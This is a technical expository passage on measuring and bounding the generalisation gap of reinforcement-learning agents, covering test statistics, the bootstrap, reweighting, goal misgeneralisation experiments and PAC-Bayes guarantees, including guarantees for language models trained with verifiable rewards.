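Test return is the most direct measure if the test environments closely resemble those in which the agent will work. The gap can help to explain a low test return. After 8 million steps, the Heist agents did no better than chance on test levels, which could mean that they had learned very little or that their learning did not transfer. Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their test return was still at chance (3.00), but their training return was 6.94, well above the 3.54 of random play. These agents had therefore learned to play the training levels, but their skill did not transfer to the test levels.

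Kirk and colleagues suggest two further uses for the gap. It can break a tie between algorithms with similar test returns. It may also matter to someone who needs an algorithm's performance in a new setting to stay close to its training performance. They might prefer an algorithm with a lower test return and a much smaller gap. That preference is reasonable only if the gap in the benchmark predicts the gap in the new setting, which is doubtful when the two involve different kinds of shift.

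Ranking algorithms by the gap alone rewards poor training performance. A policy that scored 0.5 on every level of the example would have no gap, but its test return would be 0.12 lower than the test return of the policy with a gap of 0.28. Ranking by the gap would also put the weaker of Keshari's agents first on the Procgen game StarPilot. Agents trained for 8 million steps had a gap of −0.23, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a test return of 18.35. Agents trained for 25 million steps had a gap of 2.11 and a test return of 27.87.

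## Measuring the gap and tracing its cause

To estimate the gap, researchers usually freeze the policy, draw contexts from q that were not used in training, and run the policy for one or more episodes in each. The average return estimates R(π, q). They get the training score by running the same frozen policy on its training contexts. Scores logged during training are a poor substitute because they come from earlier versions of the policy, which were often still taking random actions.

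That is enough for a claim about one policy. A claim about a training method also needs several independent training runs, since two runs of the same program can produce very different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from a single run "an anecdote". Ideally, each run trains on its own sample of contexts. If every run uses the same 200 levels, the results cannot show how much the gap depends on that particular sample.

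### Runs, contexts and episodes

Test scores vary because some training runs produce better policies than others, because some contexts are harder than others, and because luck affects each episode. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these effects separately. The experiment used small grid mazes in which an agent has to find a red ball within 32 steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 copies of an agent with memory and 30 of an agent without, then tested all of them repeatedly on the same 64 new maps. With n runs, m maps and k episodes per map, the variance of the average score is

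V(run)/n + V(map)/m + V(run × map)/(nm) + V(episode)/(nmk).

The third term arises because a map that is hard for one trained policy may be easy for another. For the agent without memory, the four variances were 0.0032, 0.0911, 0.0184 and 0.1313. Luck within an episode is the largest, but any kind of extra testing reduces its effect, whereas only extra maps reduce the effect of V(map). The table shows the 95% margin of error for the agent's success rate on new maps, calculated by putting these figures into the formula.

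| Runs | Maps | Episodes per map | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 1 | ±8.7 |
| 10 | 64 | 10 | ±8.3 |
| 100 | 64 | 1 | ±7.5 |
| 10 | 640 | 1 | ±4.3 |

The last three designs all use 6,400 test episodes, but only the one with more maps halves the margin. With 64 maps, unlimited runs and episodes would still leave a margin of ±7.4 points.

Experimenters can underestimate their uncertainty about an agent's performance on new tasks if they treat every episode as independent evidence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates an agent that attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times, with a different probability of success on each task. The agent's average score was 0.48. The standard error was 0.073 when the 20 tasks were treated as the sample, but only 0.025 when all 400 attempts were pooled. The pooled standard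 error keeps shrinking as the agent repeats the same 20 tasks, although the repeats provide no information about other tasks.

For a fixed number of episodes, the best estimate of the average comes from using as many contexts as possible, with one episode in each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 episodes in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeated attempts at the same task. Using 100 tasks with four attempts each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. But the paper also recommends a simpler formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, which would give the misleading 0.025 in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation.

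Repeated episodes in one context are still useful for showing whether a low score reflects a difficult context or bad luck, which matters for estimating worst-case return. They may also be the only option when new contexts are scarce, as when a laboratory has only a few real tables on which to test a robot arm.

### How many test contexts are enough

Suppose every return lies between 0 and 1, and the experimenter runs one episode in each of n contexts drawn independently from q. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average return misses R(π, q) by ε or more:

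P(|average − R(π, q)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 contexts guarantee a margin of ±0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many contexts. Running ten episodes in each of 74 contexts would not be enough, because episodes that share a context are not independent draws from q.

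Estimating the gap takes more data than estimating the test return alone, because the training and test returns are both uncertain. By the same inequality, estimating the difference with a margin of ±0.05 requires 1,476 test contexts and 1,476 training episodes spread evenly over the training contexts.

These are worst-case figures, which hold for any returns between 0 and 1. Less variable returns need fewer contexts. In the running example, if every easy level returned exactly 0.9 and every hard level exactly 0.5, only 52 test contexts would be needed, by a normal approximation. If each episode simply succeeded or failed, with an average success rate of 0.62, the same approximation would give about 360. That is still a lot of tests to run on a physical robot, so *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explores how to draw valid conclusions from a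 small number of real tests combined with many simulated ones.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval from the variation in the data, without assuming a normal distribution. To apply it to the gap, the experimenter draws a new set of runs from the actual runs, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each run keeps its own training score. The experimenter redraws the test contexts in the same way, uses the same redrawn contexts for every run, as in the original experiment, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form the interval.

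Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues popularised the bootstrap in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then checked how well small subsets of the runs predicted the full results. Bootstrap intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. On Procgen, they found that several published improvements had only a 50–70% probability of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game, where 50% would mean no difference.

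Agarwal and colleagues' version of the bootstrap redraws the runs within each game and treats the games as fixed, which suits a comparison on a standard benchmark. A claim about new contexts requires redrawing the contexts too. They also recommend replacing the ordinary mean with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores. This makes comparisons of algorithms less sensitive to a few extreme results, but it is risky when the scores come from different contexts, because it could discard the contexts in which the policy fails.

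Later guidance mostly agrees. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, but notes that Student's t intervals can be narrower when their assumptions hold. Neither method can make up for too few runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval typically extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

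Comparing two methods on the same contexts and random seeds removes some of the noise. Even so, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that researchers would need 11 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points on a fixed set of maps, and 43 pairs for a difference of 5 points.

### Reweighting contexts drawn from p

After testing a policy on fresh contexts from p, an experimenter can sometimes estimate its return under q without running it again. Each context c gets the weight w(c) = q(c) / p(c), which is above 1 if the context is more common under q than under p. Since p(c) w(c) = q(c), the average of w(c) times the return is an unbiased estimate of R(π, q).

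In the running example, easy levels have a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and hard levels a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. A typical sample of 1,000 levels from p contains 800 easy and 200 hard ones, which gives

(800 × 0.375 × 0.9 + 200 × 3.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.62,

the correct test return. The estimate is noisier than a direct test because it depends heavily on the 200 hard levels. A common rule of thumb, which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) attributes to Kong, puts the effective sample size at n / (1 + Var(w)). Here the variance of the weights is 1.5625, so the 1,000 levels are worth about 390 drawn directly from q.

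This rule assumes that weights and returns are unrelated. *balance* (2023), a software package for weighting survey data, uses a similar formula under the same stated assumption. In the running example, weights and returns are closely related, because hard levels have high weights and low returns. If the returns were exactly 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate above would be only as precise as a direct test on 105 levels. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n would raise this to about 760 levels. An experimenter should therefore treat 390 as a warning about lost precision and use the bootstrap to calculate the actual interval.

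Reweighting works less well as the test contexts become rarer under p. If only 1% of levels under p were hard, each hard level would have a weight of 70, and 1,000 levels sampled from p would be about as informative as 20 sampled from q. If q includes contexts outside the support of p, the method fails altogether, because those contexts never appear in the sample. For example, if 10% of test levels were of a new type, with returns anywhere between 0 and 1, the data from p could not narrow R(π, q) to a range smaller than 0.1.

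When experimenters choose the sampling distribution themselves, they can avoid this problem and make the test more efficient. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) evaluates a robot that fails about once in 2,800 attempts. The method samples dangerous scenarios more often and weights the results to correct for this. It also mixes in enough other scenarios that every scenario has some chance of appearing.

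The method also assumes that a policy's return in a given context is the same under p and q. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) similarly assumes, for one-step decisions, that the rewards for an action in a given context do not change. The assumption fails if the context labels omit something important. For example, if the slippery tables in the test kitchen are also higher than those in the laboratory, a policy's score on slippery laboratory tables may be a poor guide to its score on slippery kitchen tables.

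Finally, the contexts must be new to the policy. If the agent in the running example had partly memorised its training levels, reweighting its scores on those levels could give 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.75, well above the true test return of 0.62.

### Control runs that locate the cause

A gap of 0.28 could have several causes, and changing one thing at a time can separate them. The easiest control is to run the frozen policy on fresh contexts from p, which separates the sampling part (0.08 in the running example) from the shift part (0.20). If the sampling part were most of the gap, more training contexts would be the obvious remedy.

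A large shift part may mean only that the test environments offer less reward. The score of a second agent, trained on other contexts from q, can help to check this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, needed this control because some of their test mazes were impossible to solve. They trained agents entirely on the test distribution to show the highest realistic return. In the running example, if such an agent scored 0.76, the original policy's regret would be at least 0.14.

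The next step is to vary one factor at a time to find which change lowers performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 versions of a maze with the same walls and starting position but a different position for the cheese the agent had to find. The results formed a map of the cheese positions where each agent succeeded and failed. Libraries with adjustable physics, such as CARL, allow similar tests of friction or gravity. However, varying factors individually can miss a failure that occurs only when two change together.

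If a shift happens while an agent is running or still learning, the agent's score might have changed even without it. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) proposes introducing each shift separately and using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group without the shift.

Repeating a test in which nothing should have changed is also useful. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a robot policy that failed all eight times when the researchers retested it from the same starting conditions after reorganising their laboratory. Because the starting conditions matched, the researchers could suspect a change in the surroundings that they had not intended to test.

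To test whether hidden information causes the gap, the experimenter can train another agent that receives it. This changed the diagnosis in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. In the first runs, the agent with memory succeeded on 84% of test maps and the agent without memory on 59%, which suggested that the task required remembering parts of the maze. But an agent with memory can also count steps, and the reward for finding the ball fell with every step. Reveron-Fonseca therefore gave the time step to a larger agent without memory. Its success rate on another set of new maps rose from 65% to 92%, close to the 95% of the agent with memory. Enlarging the network alone had made little difference.

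The same control, revealing the hidden value to the agent, also works for contexts such as friction or weight, which unlike the time step stay fixed during an episode. To test whether the missing information explains a generalisation gap, the experimenter has to compare training and test scores. If revealing it raises both equally, its absence was lowering both scores and did not cause the gap.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

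An agent can get a low test return because its skills fail or because it uses them for the wrong purpose, and the return alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose an agent trains in levels where running right always leads to a coin. It will get the same training score whether it learns to seek the coin or to run right. If the coin is elsewhere in the test levels, an agent that learned to run right may still avoid every obstacle but miss the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or hits obstacles.

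The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), which used CoinRun, a Procgen game where the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was then moved to random accessible places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A lack of varied levels could not explain this, because the coin was at the end of all 100,000 and the agents therefore had no reason to prefer reaching the coin to reaching the end.

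Langosco and colleagues recognised that an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, shows why such a baseline matters. Its trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. The trained agent ran past coins it did not happen to touch, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

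The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that it got there. Yet the part of its network that predicts future reward gave the highest values just before the wall, so those predictions would have been a misleading guide to its behaviour.

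Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These proportions do not apply to every task. In three similar grid games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the wrong goal until levels that distinguished it from the right one made up about 1% of training in one game and about 10% in the other two.

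Brown and Young (2026) studied this behaviour more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Twelve agents had one target throughout, while the other 96 trained on one target and then another. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a single score, then used these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. About 90% of these predictions were correct.

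The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations they had never trained in. These preferences depended more on shape than on colour. They also reflected earlier training, since agents trained on one target and then another continued to favour features of the first, even when the two had nothing in common. An experimenter who knows only the final training distribution may be unable to predict what an agent will pursue elsewhere. These were small agents in simple mazes, but the method is widely applicable. The experimenter puts the intended goal and a plausible substitute in different places and records which one the agent reaches.

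### Leakage from the test environments

All these estimates assume that the test contexts had no influence on the policy. Experimenters can break this assumption even without training on the test contexts, if they use test scores to choose the learning rate, when to stop training or the best of several runs. The selected policy's test score then tends to be too high, because selecting by score favours lucky results as well as good policies.

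Suppose an experimenter saves 20 checkpoints, copies of the policy from different points in training, and tests each on its own 100 newly drawn contexts. Each episode either succeeds or fails, and every checkpoint has a true test return of 0.62. The best of the 20 scores will average about 0.71. If the training score is 0.90, using that best score makes the gap appear to be about 0.19 instead of 0.28. Reusing the same 100 contexts for every checkpoint does not solve the problem, because picking the highest scorer then favours policies that happen to suit those contexts. Running more episodes in them would not remove that bias.

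This practice has affected published rankings. Agarwal and colleagues found that some researchers reported the best score during training or across runs, while others reported the score at the end. Partly for this reason, an Atari algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER did far better than CURL's published results.

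The standard protection is to keep a separate set of validation contexts for making choices and to use the test contexts only once. Reveron-Fonseca trained on 64 maps, chose checkpoints on 32 others and left 64 more unused for testing until the plan for the main analysis was final. The results exclude the three training seeds used to choose learning rates. Reveron-Fonseca also compared the maps themselves to remove duplicates, since two different seeds can produce the same small maze. Two more agents were added after the test maps had been used. These agents had not encountered the test maps before either, but their results are exploratory because the comparison was made in response to the earlier results.

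If the validation contexts come from q, the final score can still be unbiased, but the policy has been chosen using information that may not be available when the agent faces an unfamiliar distribution. Choosing on contexts from p avoids this but may select a policy that performs badly under the shift. As a compromise for robots trained in simulation, *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) reweights simulator data to estimate each policy's worst-case performance over distributions close to the simulator's, so engineers need not try every policy on the real robot to find the best.

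## Bounding the gap when training and test environments share a distribution

A generalisation bound can guarantee a minimum average return on new contexts from the training results alone, so it can be used when no contexts are left for testing. It requires the training contexts to be drawn independently from p, and the new contexts to come from p too. The shift part of the gap is then zero, and the bound limits the sampling part.

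The guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, R(π, p) is at least this value", where the probability is over the draw of the training contexts. If δ = 0.01 and many experimenters each drew their own contexts, trained a policy and calculated a guarantee, at most about 1% of them would get a false one. The guarantee covers only the average return across contexts, not the return in each one.

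### From one policy to many

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the experimenter fixes a policy before drawing the n training contexts. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(R̂(π) − R(π, p) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(π, p) > R̂(π) − √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

The amount subtracted from the training score is the penalty. With 200 contexts and δ = 0.01, it is 0.107.

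Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained policy, because training selects the policy by its score on those same contexts. Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed in half of all contexts, independently of one another. The chance that a given policy succeeds in all of ten training contexts is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62%. Training would then select a policy with a perfect score, which would overstate its true return by 0.5. The inequality bounds the probability of so large an error below 1%, which is correct for a policy chosen in advance but not for one selected by its training score.

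The solution is to limit the probability that any available policy has a misleading score. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. For M policies, the sum is M exp(−2nε²). Setting this to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M policies satisfies

R(π, p) > R̂(π) − √[ln(M/δ) / (2n)].

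The guarantee therefore holds for whichever policy is selected, regardless of the training method. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M candidates is best.

In the running example, the policy scored 0.90 on its training levels and averages 0.82 under p. The table shows what the formula would guarantee with 200 training levels and δ = 0.01.

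| Policies available to the training method | Penalty | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.146 | 0.75 |
| 1 million | 0.215 | 0.69 |
| Every setting of a network with a million 32-bit weights | 235 | None |

The penalty rises slowly at first, but a neural network has so many possible settings that the bound becomes vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing useful. Reducing the penalty in the last row to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion training levels.

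*PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) describes a version of the bound in which the penalty can differ between policies. Before seeing the training contexts, the experimenter gives each policy a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/weight), so policies with larger weights have smaller penalties. The guarantee holds even if the weights are a poor guide to which policies are good. But this version is still crude when many policies behave almost identically, as neural networks with slightly different parameters often do, because it treats each policy as a separate chance of error.

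### PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by evaluating a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Researchers developed them for tasks such as image classification, where each data point is a labelled example. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applies them to robots by treating each environment as one data point. The policy replaces the classifier, the robot's behaviour in the environment replaces the predicted label, and a cost between 0 and 1 replaces the classification error. In the paper's experiments, the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

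The designer first chooses a prior, P₀, a distribution over policies that does not depend on the training environments. For 50 candidate policies, the prior might give each a probability of 1/50. The designer then simulates the policies in N training environments and uses the resulting costs to choose a second distribution, the posterior P. Despite its name, the posterior does not have to come from Bayes' rule. Once deployed, the robot draws its policy at random from P.

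The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior P has moved from the prior P₀. It is the sum of P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over all policies π. If the prior is uniform over 50 policies, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9, for a posterior that always picks the same policy, but only ln 2, or about 0.7, for one spread evenly over 25 of them. A designer can therefore reduce the penalty by spreading the posterior over policies that do equally well instead of picking one.

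For a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is √[(20 + 8.75) / 2,000] = 0.12 with 1,000 environments and √[(20 + 9.90) / 20,000] = 0.04 with 10,000. If the posterior in the running example scored 0.90 on 1,000 training levels, the guaranteed return would be 0.78, close to the true return of 0.82.

The learning algorithm chooses the posterior that minimises the right-hand side of the theorem, balancing a low training cost against a small divergence. For a finite set of policies, convex optimisation can find the best posterior. For a neural network, the posterior is a normal distribution for each weight, and gradient descent adjusts the means and variances. Gradient descent needs a cost that changes smoothly, and "collided or not" does not, so Majumdar and colleagues trained on substitutes such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They calculated the guarantee from the real cost, using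 a tighter formula that accounts for costs varying less when their average is near 0 or 1. In the running example, this formula would raise the guarantee from 0.78 to 0.81.

Their first experiment simulated a wheeled robot with a depth sensor crossing an area with 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. The robot had 50 possible steering rules. The table gives the guarantees for δ = 0.01 and the true rates, estimated from 100,000 further environments.

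| Training environments | Guaranteed collision-free rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Training on extra environments hardly improved the robot's performance but made the guarantee much tighter. A robot with a better guarantee does not always perform better. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the 50 rules with a more flexible one with ten adjustable numbers, training on 100 environments gave a higher true success rate (92.5%) but a lower guarantee (77.6%).

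They also trained a neural network to control a simulated arm that picks up objects. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm picked up 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. A similar network trained without the penalty picked up 78.0%, which suggests that the penalty also reduced overfitting.

Finally, they trained a small drone's policy in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and flew the real drone through new obstacle courses. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The theorem also covers only new environments from the training distribution, which was simulated, so it cannot guarantee success in real flights. (Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for a shifted test distribution, which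 has a larger penalty.)

They note that the method draws a policy at random, which may be undesirable where safety matters, and that better knowledge of the task could improve on their simple priors. Later work in robotics continues to use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify policies and to train them, according to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026).

### Language models with verifiable rewards

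Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises with automatic tests. Each prompt is a context and each answer is an episode. In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang derived a bound for such models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

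The model's measured average reward can differ from its true average because the measurement uses only m training prompts (the prompt error) and only n answers to each (the generation error). Sampling more answers can make the generation error as small as desired. Tightening the bound on the prompt error requires more prompts or a simpler change to the model.

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are easiest to apply when the random draws do not depend on the policy, but each candidate model draws its answers from a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues solve this by separating the noise from the model. At each step, they add a random number to the model's score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this produces exactly the model's usual probabilities. The prompt,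 the model and the noise then fully determine the answer, and the noise could have been drawn in advance. Wang and colleagues used the same method in 2019 to separate an environment's randomness from the agent's policy.

The rest of the argument is a weighted union bound. If C bits are enough to describe how training changed the model, the changed model gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power −C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average reward on new prompts is then at least its measured average minus

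(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)],

for rewards between 0 and 1. The size of the original model does not enter the formula, because only the change needs describing.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes too many parameters to give a useful bound on the gap. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" model, then trained a more restricted "student" to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student could adjust only 3,984 parameters, each rounded to one of five values, so the whole change fits in less than a kilobyte. The guarantee depends only on the student, so a complex teacher doesn't weaken it. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

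The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B in four domains. The final column of the table applies the formula to the reported figures, with δ = 0.05. It includes an extra 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training prompts, with 64 answers to each.

| Domain | Training prompts | Size of the change (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
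| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were therefore 6–11 points below the measured ones. They were also 9–51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the students had learned something that carried over to new prompts. Part of what they learned may have been the required answer format, at least for database queries, where the checker rejected answers outside a strict template.

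Compression was essential, since an ordinary adapter, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, gave a vacuous bound for the same model. Training the restricted student by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the guarantee by about 15% on average.

The guarantee assumes that the original model does not depend on the sampled training prompts. This may not hold exactly, because some of the datasets were public long before Qwen3.5 was released, and its developers may have trained it on them. Zhu and colleagues also point out that many models in use are far larger than the one they tested, and that nobody has yet shown that such models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

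### New episodes in the same environment

Similar mathematics applies to the narrower question of how well a policy will do in new episodes of the environment in which it trained. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) derive such a bound in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, first posted in 2025. They use the individual steps of T episodes in a single MDP as data. These steps are not independent, because each state depends on the one before.

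The bound accounts for this through the mixing time τ, the number of steps until the probabilities of the current state hardly depend on the starting state. A long mixing time means that successive steps provide less new information. For rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, the penalty is

√[τ (1 − γ²ᴴ)(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²))].

With a discount factor of 0.99, a mixing time of 10, a divergence of 20, δ = 0.01 and 100 long episodes, the penalty is about 11, compared with a highest possible return of 100. The amount of data required grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at this discount factor, rather than with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million, as in earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning.

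Zitouni and colleagues added the bound to a standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and tested it on four simulated robots. The modified algorithm achieved similar returns to the original, and its guarantees tightened as training progressed. They had to estimate the mixing time from how quickly correlations in the data faded. An estimate that is too low can make the guarantee false, while one that is too high only loosens it, so they used the highest estimate so far.

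None of this guarantees anything about a new context. Treating a family of MDPs as one MDP, with the context as part of the state, does not help. The theorem requires a finite mixing time, but the context stays fixed throughout an episode, so the distribution over states always depends on the starting state.

### What makes a bound vacuous

In the strictest sense, a bound is vacuous if it guarantees no more than the lowest possible return, but a bound that guarantees more can still be useless. In Heist, for example, random play averaged 3.15 out of 10 on test levels, so a guarantee of 2 would be useless. Zhu and colleagues require a guarantee to exceed the accuracy of both random guessing and the original model.

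The gap can come from a policy class that is too complex for the number of training contexts, like the million-weight network, or from long episodes, in which small differences can accumulate. One of Wang and colleagues' bounds depends on how much a change in the policy's parameters can alter the return. If each step can magnify a difference by 10%, then 128 steps can magnify it about 200,000 times. The same bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In their simulations, going from 65,600 parameters to 1.1 million would have raised the bound about fourfold, but the measured gap only rose from 0.20 to 0.42.

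A bound may therefore be vacuous because the method of calculating it was too pessimistic, even if the gap is small. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) showed this for image classifiers with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Choosing the posterior to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound gave useful guarantees where many other bounds were vacuous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that PAC-Bayes bounds help most when there are many possible policies but the good ones lie close together. A posterior can then cover the good policies without moving far from the prior.

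Testing a policy on new contexts often gives a tighter guarantee than even a useful bound. With 1,000 training contexts and a divergence of 20, the PAC-Bayes penalty was 0.12. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing one finished policy on about 160 new contexts gives the same margin at the same confidence, however complex the policy is. For the mathematics model, a test on 4,096 new prompts would have a margin of about 2 percentage points, compared with a penalty of 10.9.

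The bound allows every context to be used for training, and minimising it discourages overfitting. It limits the error in a policy's score but not the amount of experience an agent needs to find a good policy, which can be very large in some families of environments.

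## Bounding the gap when the two distributions differ

A PAC-Bayes guarantee on new contexts from p no longer holds if the agent is used under a different distribution q. The agent's average return can fall by a further R(π, p) − R(π, q), the shift part of the gap, and extra training contexts from p cannot limit this fall by themselves. Bounding the shift part also requires knowing how much p and q differ and how much the policy's return can vary between contexts.

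### Total variation distance

Suppose the policy's return lies between a and b in every context. For a finite set of contexts, the shift part is

R(π, p) − R(π, q) = Σ [p(c) − q(c)] J(π, c), summed over all c.

Both distributions add up to 1, so whatever probability q takes away from some contexts, it adds to others. The amount it moves is the total variation distance, TV(p, q). At worst, all of it moves from contexts with return b to contexts with return a, so

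|R(π, p) − R(π, q)| ≤ (b − a) TV(p, q).

In the running example, the share of hard levels rises from 20% to 70%, so the total variation distance is 0.5. If the experimenter knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the shift part is 0.5. But the policy's average return ranges only from 0.5 on hard levels to 0.9 on easy ones. If we treat each type of level as one context, the bound becomes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This equals the true shift part because all the probability that moves goes from the best type of level to the worst.

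Someone who knows both of these averages and the exact test distribution q can calculate R(π, q) by reweighting and doesn't need the bound. The bound is more useful when q is uncertain, because it holds for every distribution within the given distance of p. In this example, that includes any mix with up to 70% hard levels.

This bound also combines with the guarantees for new contexts from p. Subtracting 0.20 from the PAC-Bayes guarantee of 0.78 in the running example leaves a guarantee of 0.58 under q, close to the true 0.62. With a range of 1 instead of 0.4, the guarantee would be only 0.28.

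### Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance doesn't give a useful bound when the test contexts are all new. Suppose a robot arm trains on tables with friction drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1, and its test tables have friction drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 0.5. The ranges share only the point 0.5, which has probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1. The bound then allows the return to fall from its maximum to its minimum. The bound would be the same for test frictions between 0.1 and 0.3, although those tables are much less like the training tables.

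The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the training distribution into the test distribution. Keeping the frictions in order achieves this minimum. The lowest training friction, 0.5, moves to the lowest test friction, 0.3, and the highest, 1, moves to the highest, 0.5. The distances range evenly from 0.2 to 0.5, so W1 is their average, 0.35. If the test frictions were between 0.1 and 0.3, W1 would be 0.55.

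To turn this distance into a bound on return, the experimenter needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the return can change with the context:

|J(π, c) − J(π, c′)| ≤ L × distance(c, c′).

Each unit of probability that moves from c to c′ then changes the average return by at most L times the distance moved. Adding up these changes gives

|R(π, p) − R(π, q)| ≤ L × W1(p, q).

If L is 0.6, the arm's average return can fall by at most 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. The total variation bound is the special case where any two different contexts are a distance of 1 apart and L is the range of the return.

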